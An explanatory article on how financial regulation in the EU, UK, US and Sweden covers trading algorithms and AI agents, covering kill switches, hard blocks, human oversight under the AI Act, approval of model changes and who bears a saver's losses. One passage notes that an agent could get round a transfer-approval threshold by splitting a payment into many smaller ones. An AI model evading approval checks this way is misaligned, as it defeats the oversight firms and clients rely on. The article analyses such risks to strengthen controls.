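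In EU trading, people must be able to intervene, but automatic controls act first. The European Commission's rules require firms to block orders whose price, value or size is outside set limits, and to cap the number of messages an algorithm sends. After a strategy has been repeated a set number of times, the system must switch off automatically until a designated staff member turns it back on.

ESMA adds that traders must not be able to override these "hard blocks" on their own. It also recommends "soft blocks" at lower thresholds, which warn the trader but can be dismissed, preferably by a deliberate step such as entering the order again. The limits should apply to the whole of a large order as well as to the slices an algorithm cuts it into, because many acceptable slices could add up to a very large mistake.

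Someone must monitor an algorithm live while it is trading, and alerts must appear within five seconds. Knight's faulty program traded so fast that it could have made $12 million of unwanted trades before an alert that met this standard appeared.

Firms must also be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, which the rules call *kill functionality*. They must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order so that they can cancel selectively. The UK's *Article 12 Kill functionality* has the same wording. The European Commission also requires a plan for managing the positions that remain.

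None of these rules requires a person to approve each trade, and the Bank of England doesn't seem to want that either. According to *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026), the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June 2026 that human review is unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading. She mentioned alternatives under consideration, such as kill switches and circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. At roundtables the Bank wrote up in February, firms had also said that agentic AI challenges the idea of a "human in the loop", a person who reviews decisions before they take effect.

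Reuters reports that the Financial Stability Board's proposals keep human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size. This is compatible with Breeden's view, because a firm can wait an hour for approval of a $50 million transfer but not for approval of a small order in a fast market. An agent could bypass the threshold, even unintentionally, by splitting the transfer into a hundred payments. A firm that adopts the proposal should apply the threshold to the total, as ESMA expects for orders split into smaller ones.

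The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, contains the AI Act's rule on human oversight, which applies to consumer lending. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

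The Act doesn't require these people to look at every loan or to catch a minimum number of errors. A bank might satisfy much of it on paper with a well-designed screen and a trained reviewer who never overrides anything. Separately, under EU data protection law, an applicant whom a machine has refused without human involvement generally has the right to ask for a person to review the decision.

### What happens when the system changes after approval?

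Under the European Commission's trading rules, a person chosen by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and every substantial update to it. For each material change, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. Every year, the firm must also validate its algorithms and test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. An annual review is infrequent for a model that retrains every week, because the firm may trade with 52 versions of it between reviews.

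ESMA calls a change material if it may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance, and advises firms to consider a new test after retraining. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests only if an update moves any holding by more than 5 percentage points, and each weekly retraining raises the same holding by 0.4 points. If the firm compares each version with the previous week's, it never retests, even though the holding rises by about 21 points in a year. Comparing each version with the last one tested would trigger a test at the 13th update.

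An agent that writes itself a note after every trade is harder to fit into these rules. Each note may change what the agent does next, so it could count as a material change under ESMA's definition. No manager can sensibly approve hundreds of notes a week. A firm could instead restrict what the notes can affect, for example by letting them change the timing of orders but not the list of permitted shares. It could then test the agent at the limits of what the notes can change. ESMA's briefing doesn't discuss agents of this kind, so it is uncertain whether supervisors would accept this approach.

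The AI Act deals more directly with learning. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. A lender whose system learns only from the applicants it approved may have this problem, but the Act doesn't specify a remedy.

A high-risk system has to go through a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before release. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but Article 43 makes an exception for changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment. For example, a developer could document that a credit model will refit every month on new repayment records and describe how its performance may change. Refits within that plan would not need a new assessment, but adding a new data source, such as applicants' spending,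 might.

This is practical for systems that learn, because it lets a developer assess a range of behaviour instead of a single version. But developers of credit models carry out the assessment themselves, so they largely decide how wide the range is.

The American bank guidance sets no fixed trigger for retesting a model. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that banks normally validate a model before first use and then monitor it. How often they monitor it depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. In urgent cases, a bank may use a model before validating it, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. This resembles the first stages of a staged mandate, but the guidance leaves the bank to decide when to give a model more authority.

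### Who answers for a loss?

Firms answer to their regulators for the algorithms they use, including ones they bought. ESMA says a firm can agree by contract to divide testing and monitoring with a vendor, but the firm remains responsible. If a vendor's algorithm sends an exchange many faulty orders, the investment firm can't defend itself by blaming the vendor.

The UK also makes named individuals accountable. Under its Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager is responsible for a defined part of the firm, and the regulator can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. According to Chmiel, the Mills Review treats both sets of rules as the basis for dealing with AI and does not propose AI-specific ones. The review's recommendations were not yet policy when it came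 out in July 2026, because the FCA's board still had to consider them.

When a regulator fines a firm for poor controls, the fine doesn't normally go to the clients who lost money. A firm can also follow every rule and still lose its clients' savings in a falling market. To get money back, a client usually has to show that someone broke a duty owed to them and that the breach caused the loss.

### The same loss with a manager and with an agent

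Suppose a saver in Stockholm has 1 million kronor and can't afford to lose more than 15% of it. An algorithm puts most of the money into a few technology shares, which fall, and she loses 300,000 kronor. Her legal position depends heavily on whose algorithm it was.

Sweden already has licensed services that work this way. Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI* describes Avanza Sigma, in which an algorithm selects individual shares for clients with at least 1 million kronor. It costs 0.55% to 0.85% a year, or 5,500 to 8,500 kronor on the minimum investment. A saver can instead connect her own agent to an ordinary brokerage account.

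| | Licensed manager's algorithm | Saver's own agent at a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check that the strategy suits her? | The manager | Nobody |
| Who can step in? | The manager's staff, or the saver by ending the contract | The saver, or the broker if an order breaks its limits |
| What if the strategy was unsuitable? | She can claim against the manager | She normally bears the loss |
| What if there was a technical fault? | She can claim against the manager | She has to show whose fault it was |
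| What if the model changes? | The manager has to oversee the change | The developer can replace it without her broker's approval |

A licensed manager has to find out about a client's goals, finances and tolerance for loss before investing the money. If the saver said she couldn't lose more than 15%, and the manager chose a portfolio that could easily lose 30%, she has a good case. If she knowingly accepted that risk, she probably doesn't, because a licence doesn't guarantee returns. Either way, she can complain to the firm, which a regulator supervises.

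She has much less with her own agent. Realtid writes that no authority in Sweden is responsible for supervising private people's own agents. The Swedish regulator, Finansinspektionen, has supported a proposal for it to oversee AI under the AI Act, but that role would cover financial firms' systems. In March 2025, it and ESMA had warned that public AI tools have no duty to act in a customer's best interest.

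Brokers take a similar view. Robinhood told Adoni that "customers are solely responsible for how the agents are built" and for what they do. Sophie Gerber, who runs an Australian regulatory reporting company, agrees that people who give an agent permission to trade are as responsible as if they had made the trades themselves. Neither statement is a court ruling, and Robinhood benefits if customers are held responsible. Still, if the agent stayed within its permissions and the broker carried out its orders correctly, the saver would probably bear the loss.

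The broker still has its own duties. If its software placed an order twice, or let the agent spend more than the account's cap, the saver would have a claim based on the broker's mistake. ESMA's briefing may add to these duties. When one market participant's algorithm creates an order and another participant executes it, ESMA treats the second as engaged in algorithmic trading. If only one of them is an investment firm, that firm is responsible for complying with RTS 6.

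If this covers retail customers, a European broker must apply its own blocks and stop switch to its customers' agents. The briefing doesn't mention retail customers, so including them is an inference. These controls would do little for the saver in Stockholm, because her agent placed normal-sized orders for shares that were wrong for her.

She would be better protected if the broker supplied the agent and let it choose her investments. The broker would then probably be managing her portfolio, which requires a licence and a check that the strategy suits her. The two agents might run on the same language model and buy the same shares. Christiana Aristidou, a Cypriot technology lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, says a broker should take particular care if an agent favours products that earn the broker more commission.

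The saver could also try to claim against the company that developed the language model. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help her. She would have to rely on her contract with the developer, which wrote the terms.

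Any claim would also need evidence. Aristidou told Adoni that a court may first have to ask whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. That would require records of the saver's original instructions, the data the agent saw, the version of the agent that acted, and the broker's warnings and blocks. The broker has some of these records and the developer may have others. A saver who keeps only a profit-and-loss statement will find it hard to show that an agent ignored her instructions rather than reasonably misunderstood them.

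### Adapt the existing rules or write new ones?

The best argument for adapting existing rules is that they depend on what a firm does, not on how its software works. RTS 6 dates from 2016, before modern language models, but a cap on order size works just as well on an agent's orders as on an older program's. New rules for "agents" would have to define the word, which vendors already use loosely. The AI Act has no separate category for agents, and its high-risk duties were postponed before they took effect.

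Supervisors also already know how to enforce existing rules. Nauman Anees, who heads the broker ThinkMarkets, told Adoni that any AI rules would be difficult to implement and enforce. His company sells a tool that connects agents to brokerage accounts, so he would bear some of the cost of such rules, but enforcement is a fair concern when the agent runs on a customer's laptop.

Rules for financial firms don't reach everyone who influences financial decisions, though. Chmiel reports that roughly nine million UK adults ask AI apps financial questions, and that only about two in five correctly identify what protection they have. A duty that applies to brokers whatever technology they use doesn't help someone who takes advice from a general chatbot and buys the shares elsewhere. Regulators would need new powers to impose a similar duty on the chatbot's developer, unless the chatbot already counts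 as giving regulated advice.

Existing rules may also miss harm that no single firm causes. Mills, quoted by CIO Dive, expects the risk to shift from harm within one firm towards "system-wide harms" as firms and consumers delegate more. Of ten major brokers and platforms that let customers connect agents, nine allow Claude, according to Adoni. If 50,000 agents that use the same model each sold $4,000 of the same share within a minute, they would sell $200 million of it without any single order exceeding a normal limit. A broker could detect this among its own customers but not across the market. Exchanges can halt trading in the share, but only after the price has moved.

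*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that the April guidance leaves bankers to work out the problems of agentic AI for themselves. Cautious banks may then avoid useful systems while less cautious banks install dangerous ones, and none of them knows how an examiner will judge its choice.

For firms, adapting the existing rules looks better than writing new ones. Firms already have to limit, monitor and stop their algorithms, and regulators could close most of the remaining gaps by explaining how the rules on changes apply to a system that learns. The case for new rules is stronger for customers' own agents, where the current rules mostly leave the loss with the customer. Narrow rules might be enough, such as requiring brokers to enforce the limits a customer sets, keep a record of what each agent did and state plainly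 who bears the losses.

Aristidou expects a broader check, called "Know Your Agent", alongside the identity checks that brokers already run on customers. It would establish which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. The check would raise brokers' costs and work only for agents that connect openly. An agent that logs in to the ordinary website with the customer's password could look just like the customer to the broker.
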